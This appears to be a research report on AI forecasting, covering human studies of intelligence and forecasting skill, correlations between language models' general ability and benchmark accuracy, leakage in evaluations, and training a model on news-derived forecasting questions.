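Chandak and colleagues used language models to generate forecasting questions from about 248,000 English-language articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. One model wrote three questions from each article, nearly 745,000 in all. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and chose the best remaining question from each article. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained their own answers, so the second model rewrote them,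 and a text search removed any that still contained the answer. The researchers also excluded questions that had numerical answers or concerned events before 2024, which left 52,183 questions.

Recent projects had trained models on about 10,000 questions from prediction markets, websites where people bet on events. Lee and colleagues want to add public databases and web pages, which they estimate could raise the total above 100,000. They note that DBnomics, an economic database, advertises about a billion time series, and that researchers post about 20,000 papers a month to a single preprint server. They also cite a project in which a model learned to predict which of two AI research ideas would perform better. It was right 77% of the time, while models without this training did no better than chance.

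Almost any dated record can supply questions in the same way. A hospital could have a model read the first half of a patient's notes and predict how the illness develops. A software company could have a model predict whether a code change will fail a test, then run the test to check. Practice on such questions might improve a model's medical knowledge or programming, which are among the general capabilities that safety researchers are wary of advancing.

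The supply of useful training questions is more limited than these examples suggest. Each new model's training data covers more past events, so old questions gradually lose their value for training. Lee and colleagues propose inventing news reports in which events turned out differently, so that a model would have to reason from the reports instead of recalling the outcome. Large numbers of questions can also teach a model little when their answers share a cause. A recession affects hundreds of economic figures at once, and a model that trains on all of them may learn mainly that the economy was shrinking. Presidential elections are too rare and too different from one another to provide many comparable examples.

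The argument from abundant data is also stronger for forecasting in general than for geopolitical forecasting. A model trained on medical records, software, company accounts and news is exposed to a much wider range of problems than one trained only on wars, elections and treaties. A safety team could avoid much of the variety that makes general improvement likely by training only on geopolitical questions. But if the team published its method for turning articles into questions, other developers could use it on any subject.

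## Does general intelligence predict forecasting skill in people?

People who do well on intelligence tests also tend to forecast better, but studies disagree about how much. The 2022 argument that forecasting is a separate skill relied on a geopolitical tournament in which the correlation was about 0.2. Later studies, with longer tests and a different kind of question, found a correlation of about 0.7. Squaring these correlations shows that intelligence scores predicted about 4% of the variation in forecasting performance in the tournament and about half in the later studies.

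### The tournament of 2011 to 2013

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament to find better ways of predicting world events. Five university groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project won. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, the project's researchers studied 743 of their volunteers who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. These volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. Their average Brier score was 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. Giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53.

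The volunteers took about two hours of tests before they could enter. To measure intelligence, the researchers used 12 Raven's matrices, which are puzzles about patterns of shapes, and three arithmetic questions. They also used two versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has questions with tempting wrong answers. One question is whether roses must be flowers if all flowers have petals and roses have petals. The correct answer is no. Two true/false tests covered political knowledge, such as whether Armenia and Azerbaijan had settled their border dispute.

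Volunteers completed three questionnaires on open-mindedness. The first covered their willingness to consider evidence against their beliefs, and the second covered their desire to reach conclusions quickly. In the third, they rated themselves as "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, or "foxes", who use many small ones.

Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each person's Brier score with other people's scores on the same question. This kept people from looking skilled by picking easy questions. In the table, a positive number means people with more of the quality were more accurate.

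| Quality | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.23 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.15 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test, extended version | 0.14 |
| Arithmetic | 0.09 |
| Intelligence, combined score | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge, combined score | 0.22 |
| Willingness to consider opposing evidence | 0.10 |
| Wish to reach conclusions quickly | −0.03 |
| Thinking like a hedgehog | −0.09 |
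| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on each question | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

The paper's text also gives a correlation of 0.59 between political knowledge and accuracy, but its table shows that 0.59 is the correlation between the two knowledge tests.

Intelligence mattered about as much as political knowledge, and much less than effort. Volunteers who returned to a question whenever there was news tended to beat more intelligent ones who answered only once. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a summary of these data, says that intelligence "didn't steal the show". Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, explaining about 10% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters. Adding training, teamwork, time and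 updating raised the correlation to 0.64, or about 41% of the variance.

### How intelligence seems to help

The researchers also fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how much of the relationship between two variables runs through a third. They treated intelligence as what the four ability tests had in common, and political knowledge as what its own measures had in common.

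In the model's units, a one-point rise in intelligence went with a direct improvement of 0.24 in accuracy. It also went with a rise of 0.34 in how often people updated their forecasts, and each point of updating improved accuracy by 0.35. The indirect effect through updating was therefore 0.34 × 0.35 = 0.12, a third of the total effect of 0.36. For political knowledge, the direct effect was 0.16 and the indirect effect was about 0.11.

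More intelligent volunteers revised their forecasts more often, and their initial forecasts were also better. When the researchers used only each person's first forecast on a question, updating stopped mattering, as expected, while the link with intelligence and the other relationships remained strong.

The model can't show what caused what, because the researchers did not control how intelligent, knowledgeable or diligent people were. They point out that knowledgeable volunteers may have enjoyed the tournament more and so worked harder, or that working harder may have made volunteers more knowledgeable. But they assigned training and teamwork at random, so those effects are easier to interpret.

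### Practice and the link with intelligence

The researchers also tested whether practice makes intelligence less important. Some psychologists think expertise requires exceptional ability, while others think that, above a moderately high level of ability, long and careful practice matters more. If the second group is right, intelligence should predict accuracy well early in a tournament and less well later.

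The correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Using the first and last 30 or 40 questions gave similar results. This is some evidence that forecasters can partly make up for lower ability with practice, but the later questions were different from the early ones and may have depended less on the kind of reasoning Raven's tests measure.

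Data from all four years of the project also make practice a less convincing explanation. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that forecasters with a previous year's experience were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. In the third year, untrained veterans had an average Brier score of 0.36, against 0.33 for untrained newcomers (lower is better). The comparison slightly disadvantages the veterans because the project moved its best forecasters into separate teams each year. Even so, if a year of experience does not noticeably improve accuracy, it seems unlikely to make up for differences in intelligence.

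Chang and colleagues combined Raven's, arithmetic and Cognitive Reflection scores into one measure of ability. It accounted for 4% to 6% of the variation in accuracy each year, a correlation of about 0.20 to 0.24. Raven's scores alone had no clear link with accuracy in the last two years, but the other two tests did. The overall link was stable across years, but this is weaker evidence about the effects of practice because almost nine in ten of the fourth-year forecasters were new.

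### Why the raw correlation may be too low

The volunteers were unusually able. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they averaged 8.56 out of 12 on the Raven's puzzles, compared with 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. Their Cognitive Reflection scores were close to those of MIT students. A study that includes few people of average or low ability can understate how well intelligence predicts forecasting skill.

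Statisticians can correct for this narrow range if they know how much more widely ability varies in the general population. The paper gives the students' average but not the spread of their scores, so the size of the correction is uncertain. If ability varied 1.5 times as much in the population as among the volunteers, the correlation of 0.23 would become

0.23 × 1.5 ÷ √(1 − 0.23² + 0.23² × 1.5²) = 0.33.

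If it varied only 1.2 times as much, the result would be 0.27. A small correction may be more realistic, because scores can have a high average without having a narrow range, and the volunteers' Raven's scores ran from 0 to 12.

Errors in measurement also hide part of the link. An unlucky forecaster can score badly after sound reasoning, and a tired one can miss easy puzzles. Researchers describe such noise with a reliability score, which is 1 if a measure has no random error and 0 if it is nothing but error. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together gives an estimate without the noise. The reliability was 0.88 for the Brier scores and 0.71 for the Raven's puzzles, so the estimate is

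0.23 ÷ √(0.88 × 0.71) = 0.29.

Most of this correction comes from the puzzles, because the Brier scores were fairly reliable. The volunteers answered an average of 121 questions each, enough for much of the luck to even out. The 100 best forecasters on the first 25 questions stayed ahead of the 100 worst for the rest of the two years. The arithmetic test had a reliability of only 0.11 because almost everyone got the questions right, so its correlation of 0.09 is very weak evidence about whether numerical ability matters.

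If intelligence scores are spread 1.5 times as widely in the population as among the volunteers, applying both corrections gives a correlation of about 0.42, nearly twice the raw figure. This kind of intelligence would still leave more than four-fifths of the differences between forecasters unexplained.

### Later tests of forecasting talent

Researchers have since looked for tests that identify good forecasters faster than a tournament, which takes months. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied two seasons of another geopolitical tournament and again found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) report that a forecaster's past accuracy is a better predictor than intelligence. Forecasting is not unusual in this respect, since last year's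 mathematics marks probably predict this year's better than an IQ test does.

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues found a much stronger link in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024). They gave people tests that took about 103 minutes in total and produced 20 scores. The tests included Raven's matrices, vocabulary, number series and graph reading. One of the most informative measured denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer, say, 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because 8 is more than 1.

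The participants also forecast 15 questions in the first study and 36 in the second, all selected from Zou and colleagues' collection. Overall test performance correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71 among the 170 people in the first study and 0.67 among the 1,194 in the second. Even a set of short tests that took about 17 minutes correlated at 0.61 with accuracy in the first study.

Several differences could explain why these figures are so much higher than those from the tournament:

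- Twenty scores together measure ability more reliably than 12 puzzles do. The researchers also recruited the first group on Facebook, rather than through professional societies and universities, so its members may have varied more in ability.
- The participants made their forecasts in a survey instead of revising them for months, which left less room for differences in diligence.
- Some of the tests closely resembled forecasting. They asked people to continue a series of numbers or to revise a probability after new evidence, so the combined score measured more than general intelligence.
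- The questions asked for the future value of a time series, such as an economic figure. Success may depend more on numerical skill than it does when the question is whether a president will fall.
- Careless participants would have done badly on both the tests and the forecasts, which would raise the correlation even if carelessness has little to do with intelligence.

So the tournament figure probably underestimates how much general intelligence matters for geopolitical forecasting, and the later figure probably overestimates it.

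*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from the same research project, offers better evidence that some of the skill is distinct from intelligence. This one-hour test accounts for 75% of the differences in people's accuracy, partly because it includes real forecasting questions. The researchers found that Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities correctly as evidence arrives) and sensitivity to base rates predicted accuracy even after they controlled for traditional measures of intelligence.

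This supports the view that forecasting is a separate skill, but less strongly than it may seem, because a doctor interpreting a test result and an engineer tracing a fault also need base rates and Bayesian reasoning. A machine that learned from geopolitical questions to reason better about probability could well improve at those tasks too.

### Whether intelligence stops mattering at the extremes

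Zou and colleagues also claimed that IQ hardly predicts forecasting ability at the extremes. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* does not show this. Its researchers did not calculate separate correlations for the most intelligent volunteers or for the most accurate ones. They also left the superforecasters, the top 2% after the first year, out of the main analysis, though including them did not change the results. They concluded that the best forecasters were more intelligent than the rest of an already able group, which is evidence against the claim.

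*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) gives four explanations for superforecasters' success: cognitive ability, task-specific skills, motivation and stimulating surroundings. It describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of *Superforecasting* notes that many superforecasters have doctorates in mathematics or teach it at university. Others have no formal background in the subject, so exceptional mathematical training helps but is not essential.

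The best support for the claim comes from the tests themselves. Merkle and colleagues estimated how precisely each test measures people at different levels, and found that most distinguish weak performers from average ones better than good performers from excellent ones. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Telling the Future's commentary on the newer test, reports that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters. About a third of known superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile on it.

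But an intelligence test that is too easy for the best forecasters can't show whether differences in intelligence matter among them. If a school tested its top mathematics class on simple multiplication, the scores would hardly predict who would win a mathematics prize, even though mathematical ability would still matter.

Even a perfect intelligence test would predict forecasting skill less well among the most intelligent people, because they differ less from one another in intelligence. Suppose intelligence and forecasting skill both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.40 across the population. Among the most intelligent tenth, the correlation would be only about 0.18, even if each extra point of intelligence improved their forecasts as much as anyone else's. We should therefore expect a weak correlation in this group whether or not intelligence stops helping there.

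### What the training experiments show

The Good Judgment Project also tested whether people can learn to forecast. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave some volunteers a lesson of about 45 minutes and others none. One version taught probabilistic reasoning, such as starting from similar past cases, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. Another taught people to imagine different scenarios. The researchers also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams.

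In the first year, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.40 in the middle of a question's life, on the 0-to-2 scale. People working alone with probability training scored 0.36, and trained people in teams scored 0.30. In the second year, however, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in a question's first week, scoring 0.40 against 0.38.

Chang and colleagues studied the training for four years. The last column of the table shows the gap between trained and untrained forecasters divided by the typical spread of scores within each group, a common measure of effect size.

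| Year | Untrained, Brier score (0 to 2) | Trained, Brier score (0 to 2) | Reported improvement | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (probability training) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.28 |

These are useful gains from less than an hour's training. They may not apply to everyone, because the analysis covered only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. After the first year, Chang and colleagues found no sign that training helped people with higher test scores more or less than others, so ability and training seem to have contributed separately.

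Broad skills such as mathematics can be taught, so the success of the training does not show that forecasting is a narrow skill. The researchers did not test whether the benefit carried over to other tasks, which would have required giving trained and untrained forecasters the same problems in, for example, medicine or business planning.

The lesson also taught fairly general skills. In the fourth year, trained volunteers could record which of its principles they had used in each forecast. Those who reported comparing an event with similar past cases made more accurate forecasts. The principles about politics, such as knowing the main players and the rules of institutions, had no clear link with accuracy. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because people chose which principles to use, perhaps according to the question. Still, the most useful part of the lesson seems to have been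 the habit of comparing an event with similar past cases, which would also help someone estimate how long a building project will take. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research in which statistics courses improved people's reasoning about probability, which suggests that people can apply such habits outside the subject in which they learned them.

### From people to machines

The limits of inferring from people to machines are easier to see with numbers. Suppose forecasting skill is the sum of two parts,

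F = G + S,

where G is the contribution of general ability and S is everything specific to forecasting. If S varies twice as much as G across people, and the two are unrelated, the correlation between general ability and forecasting skill is 1 ÷ √(1² + 2²) = 0.45. Now suppose that a team trains a machine on forecasting questions and its skill rises by three points. All three could come from S, in which case there would be no spillover, or all three could come from G. The correlation of 0.45 is compatible with both, because it depends on how much people already differ in G and S, and the machine's improvement depends on what the training changes.

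Whether the true correlation between general intelligence and forecasting skill in people is 0.2 or 0.7, it is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers can train a machine to forecast without making it more capable in general.

The human figures are also a poor guide to machines because so much of the difference between human forecasters comes from effort. People get bored, have jobs and forget to check the news, while a machine can reconsider every forecast each morning if someone pays for the computing. If all machines update equally often, updating can't explain why one is better than another, and general ability may account for more of the remaining differences. The strong correlations in Merkle and colleagues' studies, where nobody had months to update, are consistent with this. Researchers can test directly whether more capable models forecast better.

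The training experiments are more useful for thinking about machines because researchers changed something and observed the effect. An hour of training improved people's forecasts for months, almost certainly by helping them use abilities they already had. A developer could try the same with a fixed model by instructing it to start with similar past cases. The gain might be smaller for a modern model, since its training data probably already includes plenty of forecasting advice.

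Chang and colleagues suggest that employers who want accurate forecasts could select applicants for cognitive ability. This makes nobody more intelligent, because the applicants already have the ability. A safety team can likewise choose the strongest model that an AI company has released. Unlike an employer, it can also train a stronger model, and only then does it add to general capabilities.

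## Do generally stronger models forecast better?

AI models that score higher on general tests usually forecast better. Among 23 models on one leading forecasting test, the correlation between general ability and accuracy was about 0.68, close to the highest correlations found in studies of people. But the link is weaker in some settings, and more capable models do worse on one kind of question.

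### Ranking the same models twice

Researchers can test the link by ranking a set of models on general ability, ranking them again on forecasting accuracy, and measuring how well the two rankings agree. Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on general tests and A, C, B, D, E on forecasting, so that only B and C swap places. Spearman's rank correlation uses d, the difference between a model's two ranks, which is 1 for B and C and 0 for the others. With n models, the correlation is

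1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9.

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and opposite rankings give −1.

*CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests models' predictions about a simulated world, reports a rank correlation of 0.9 between its scores and those of an established forecasting test. This is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from only five models. Of the 120 ways to order five models, five give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a result this high would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A useful estimate needs dozens of models, preferably from several companies, because one company's models share much of their data and training.

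### Combining many tests into one general score

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes how to measure a model's general ability with a single number. The aim was to find out whether supposed tests of AI safety really measure general capabilities.

They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, and rescaled each test to the same average and spread so that none would dominate. They then used principal component analysis to find the weights that make the weighted total vary most from model to model, and called this total the capabilities score. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and the older and smaller Llama-2 7B scored −1.86. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their results on each safety test.

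Their main analysis tests calibration but not forecasting. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, models with more correct answers nearly always had better Brier scores (correlation 0.955). Calibration error was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.20).

The two results differ because a Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, which is smaller when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones more sharply. The cautious forecaster in the earlier example, who said 60% for events that happened 90% of the time, owed half of the score of 0.18 to each term:

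(0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

Correcting the probabilities removes only the first term, while more capable models seem to do better mostly on the second. Ren and colleagues therefore argue that the Brier score may fairly compare calibration methods on one model but is misleading as a measure of calibration across models.

These results come from an exam whose answers already exist. Some future events are impossible to predict, so accuracy may be less closely related to general ability in forecasting than on the exam.

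### ForecastBench and general ability

Most of the direct evidence comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In its original design, the organisers released 1,000 questions about future events every two weeks (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Half asked about single events and half about pairs, such as whether the US stock market would reach a record high and the economy would also enter a recession.

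"Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates "dataset questions" from public databases, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise at least 10% by a certain date.

The researchers also gave 200 of the single-event questions to two groups of people. Five hundred members of the public each answered 20 of them in a one-hour survey. Thirty-nine superforecasters had nine days and could read one another's reasoning from about halfway through. The researchers scored each group's median forecast.

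| Forecaster, mid-2024 | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best AI model, shown market prices | 0.122 |
| Best AI model, not shown market prices | 0.136 |

Karger and colleagues measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Models with higher Arena ratings tended to forecast better, with a correlation of −0.68 between ratings and Brier scores (lower Brier scores are better). A rating 100 points higher went with a Brier score about 0.03 lower, slightly more than the gap between the public and the superforecasters. Brier scores had almost the same correlation, −0.67, with the logarithm of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). Ten times as much compute went with a Brier score about 0.028 lower, though this result was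 only just statistically significant.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.68, among 23 models, between ForecastBench scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one general score. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.85.

The correlation of 0.68 suggests that forecasting depends on general ability somewhat less than a typical exam does. In Ren and colleagues' data, the general score explained 70.8% of the variation in ordinary tests, so a typical test must have correlated with it at about √0.708 = 0.84. The comparison is rough because the models and the general scores were different. Luck also affects forecasts more than exam answers, which lowers the correlation even if forecasting requires no separate skill.

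Lee, Merrill and Karger also built a test from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60, then predicts, for example, whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Performance on the test had a correlation with the Epoch index of 0.63 for predictions 30 turns ahead and 0.48 across all periods. The nine models that the researchers examined closely made almost no mistakes on questions about the report itself, so most of their wrong predictions did not come from misreading it.

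### Geopolitical questions and data series

The correlation of 0.68 with the Epoch index covers only ForecastBench's dataset questions, many of which have little to do with political judgement. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that questions about interest rates, share prices and temperatures favour machines because they have plentiful past records and clear base rates. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute also considers market questions in some ways a better test of human-like skill than dataset questions.

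Both categories mix geopolitical questions with others. A dataset question about protests in Niger is political, but a forecaster can answer it mostly from past counts. Good Judgment points out that some market questions are also about numbers, such as casualties in an ongoing war or the price of a commodity on a given day. None of the correlations above is for geopolitical questions alone.

Models also do much worse on market questions when they aren't given the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, compares the organisers' own test models with and without the price. It uses the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price.

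A strong model can therefore do fairly well on market questions by staying close to the price it is given. Good Judgment quotes the ForecastBench team's finding that GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Relying on a good source is sensible, but much easier than predicting independently whether a government will fall.

### Models that do not fit the pattern

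If forecasting is a separate skill, some models should forecast much better or worse than their general ability would suggest. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) compares models by giving them the same instructions and scoring them on Metaculus' open questions. In its spring 2026 ranking, GPT-5.1 came first with an average score of 11.3 relative to the other models, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 with 8.6. OpenAI's o3, which was about a year old, came fourth. These surprises could easily be luck, because the 95% intervals for GPT-5.1 (7.2 to 15.5) and GPT-5.2 (5.1 to 12.1) overlap.

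A clearer exception is Foresight-32B, a small model that the company Lightning Rod trained on past forecasting questions. Metaculus (2026) reports that its Brier score (lower is better) on Metaculus questions was 0.179, against 0.211 for a model about seven times its size without this training. It also reached first place for sports on Prophet Arena, which scores forecasts made before the outcome is known. So a model can forecast better than its size suggests, though success at sports does not show that it would do as well on wars and elections.

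Surprisingly, stronger models do worse on some entire classes of question. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to predict quantities instead of answering yes or no. Models gave five values for each quantity, including one that they estimated the outcome had only a 10% chance of exceeding. The researchers scored these forecasts with a measure that works like the Brier score but adds up the errors at every possible threshold, so a wildly high estimate is heavily penalized.

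Stronger models made better short-range predictions in Freeciv (correlation 0.67) but worse ones at the longest range (−0.42). To find out why, the researchers generated artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced them. Stronger models again did worse (−0.62). They did better (0.61) when infections grew steadily instead of exponentially but could still collapse.

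The same reversal occurred with real data on COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation. These cases are a weaker test because the researchers picked them knowing that the trend broke. But the researchers also tested the models on every usable season of US measles from 1928 to 1962, and stronger models predicted cases better two weeks ahead and worse 16 weeks ahead.

Stronger models seem to detect rapid growth more readily and then extrapolate it too far. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, its output included the possibility that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but its middle estimate was still about seven million times too high.

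This is good evidence that general ability does not guarantee good forecasts, but it has limited bearing on most geopolitical questions. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same predictions as answers to yes/no questions, stronger models again did better. Models also did better when they knew what the numbers represented. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 outbreak changed the correlation from −0.49 to 0.39, although similar information made no difference for hyperinflation. This fault is a small concern when forecasting whether a president will resign and a larger one when forecasting refugee numbers or battle deaths.

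*TSRBench* (2026) also found an exception in statistical forecasting. Larger language models were better at most tasks involving numerical series, such as describing and reasoning about them, but worse at predicting what came next, with a correlation of −0.55 between size and prediction performance. Among models that also process images, size made almost no difference to prediction.

### How leakage and fresh knowledge distort the comparison

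Leakage can make the link between general ability and forecasting look stronger than it is. Testing models on old questions favors newer ones, because their training data is more likely to include the outcomes. Newer models also tend to be more capable, so the ranking by forecasting accuracy will resemble the ranking by general ability even if the newer models score higher only because they were trained on more of the answers.

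Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a study Metaculus cites, found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models answered as if they did not know the outcomes. Metaculus advises using a strict cut-off date for tests on past events, citing *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025).

These faults have undermined several claims that machines match superforecasters. Metaculus considers the report on AIA Forecaster the most careful of these claims. On two past rounds of ForecastBench, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. Even this little leakage can matter, because a single article that gives away the answer can turn a doubtful forecast into a near-certain one. They also tested the system on 64 live questions, too few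 to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

ForecastBench avoids this kind of leakage because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. Newer models still have an advantage, since their training data covers more recent events. Daily Oracle found that models' performance on true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their knowledge became out of date. Giving every model the same news articles reduced the decline but did not remove it. Part of the correlation between general ability and forecasting performance may therefore reflect how recent a model's training data is.

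### Machines against the best human forecasters

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Metaculus has tracked this change most directly, by comparing a team of its best bots with a team of professional forecasters ("Pros") on the same live questions. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros were better.

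| Tournament | Bots against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The spring 2026 result comes from 99 questions, and the Pros' small lead could easily be due to chance. They did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Metaculus also found that nine of the ten individual Pros scored higher than every individual bot.

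Machines overtook the general public earlier. Metaculus notes that the public's median forecast fell from second to 22nd place on ForecastBench in about a year, by October 2025. But ranking machines against large crowds can make them look better than they are. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. It also came 33rd among the only 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

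The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems on ForecastBench from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, so a difference that large would be quite likely even if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list that covers only dataset questions. Superforecasters were still narrowly first overall that month, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

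Market questions had been the superforecasters' main strength. In April 2026 they led the nearest machine 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, but by August Cassi's system led them 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' score fell even though they had made no new forecasts. Dominus explains that the conversion to the index depends on the difficulty of the whole question set, so scores should only be compared on the same date.

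Neither side has clearly beaten the market. Dominus tested 527 entries and found 442 significantly less accurate than the market price they had seen. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

The human scores on ForecastBench also date from July 2024 and cover different questions, so the organisers have to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment argues that the superforecasters had too many questions, too little time and no teams, which probably made them less accurate than they could have been. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, by contrast, objected that comparing one model with the median of a group of people was unfair to the model. Averaging cancels out many individual errors, and leading AI entries now use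 it too. The institute plans to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

AI systems have also begun to win open contests. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and a system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal cup for the first time. Others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI models took the top two places.

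A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. If five people and five machines were equally good, a machine would win half the time. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Still, the results are what we would expect if the best machines and people were now about equal.

The leading entries are usually specialised systems that use several models and extensive searches. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. Experts consulted for it thought that machines were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Leaders in a crisis often need this kind of forecast, such as whether sending warships would make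 an invasion less likely.

### What the correlation says about cause

The correlation across models is good evidence that general progress improves forecasting. AI companies have made their models more capable mainly with more compute, more data and training on tasks such as programming, and the models have also become better forecasters. Metaculus found that the choice of model mattered most to a bot's success in its first four tournaments, and that better instructions alone could not make a weaker model match the best.

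The correlation does not show that work on forecasting produces general progress, because hardly any of the models compared became more capable through such work. The rankings would look much the same whether training on forecasts had a large effect on general ability or none.

In the comparison by Karger and colleagues, for example, a Brier score 0.03 lower was associated with an Arena score about 100 points higher. But a model trained on old questions might lower its Brier score by 0.03 without gaining any Arena points.

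Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property is highly correlated with general capabilities, it will probably improve anyway as models become more capable, so safety researchers should work on something else. Applied to forecasting, this is a reason to leave most of the work to AI companies even if there is no spillover. The argument is weaker for the parts of forecasting that general progress does not improve. For example, stronger models tend to extrapolate rapid growth too far. This may get worse if nobody works on it, so correcting it could improve the safety-capabilities balance.

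## Does training a model to forecast improve anything else?

Training a language model on forecasting questions can improve its calibration on science and general-knowledge tests. It is much less clear that it improves accuracy on those tests, and practice on one kind of forecasting question doesn't always help with another. Most of the evidence comes from OpenForecaster, which Chandak and colleagues trained on 52,183 questions they had generated from news articles.

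### How the researchers trained OpenForecaster

Chandak and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion weights and which its developers had already trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers' own questions required a short answer, such as a person's name or a place, and they added 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. All news passages supplied with a question dated from at least a month before the outcome.

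The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's answers to the same question. The model wrote eight answers to each question and gave a probability that each was right. A smaller language model scored the answers, and the training program adjusted the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. A small penalty kept the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. The penalty protects the model's existing abilities but probably also limits any improvement on other tasks.

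An answer with a stated probability of q earned

1 + 1 − (1 − q)² if it was right, and −q² if it was wrong.

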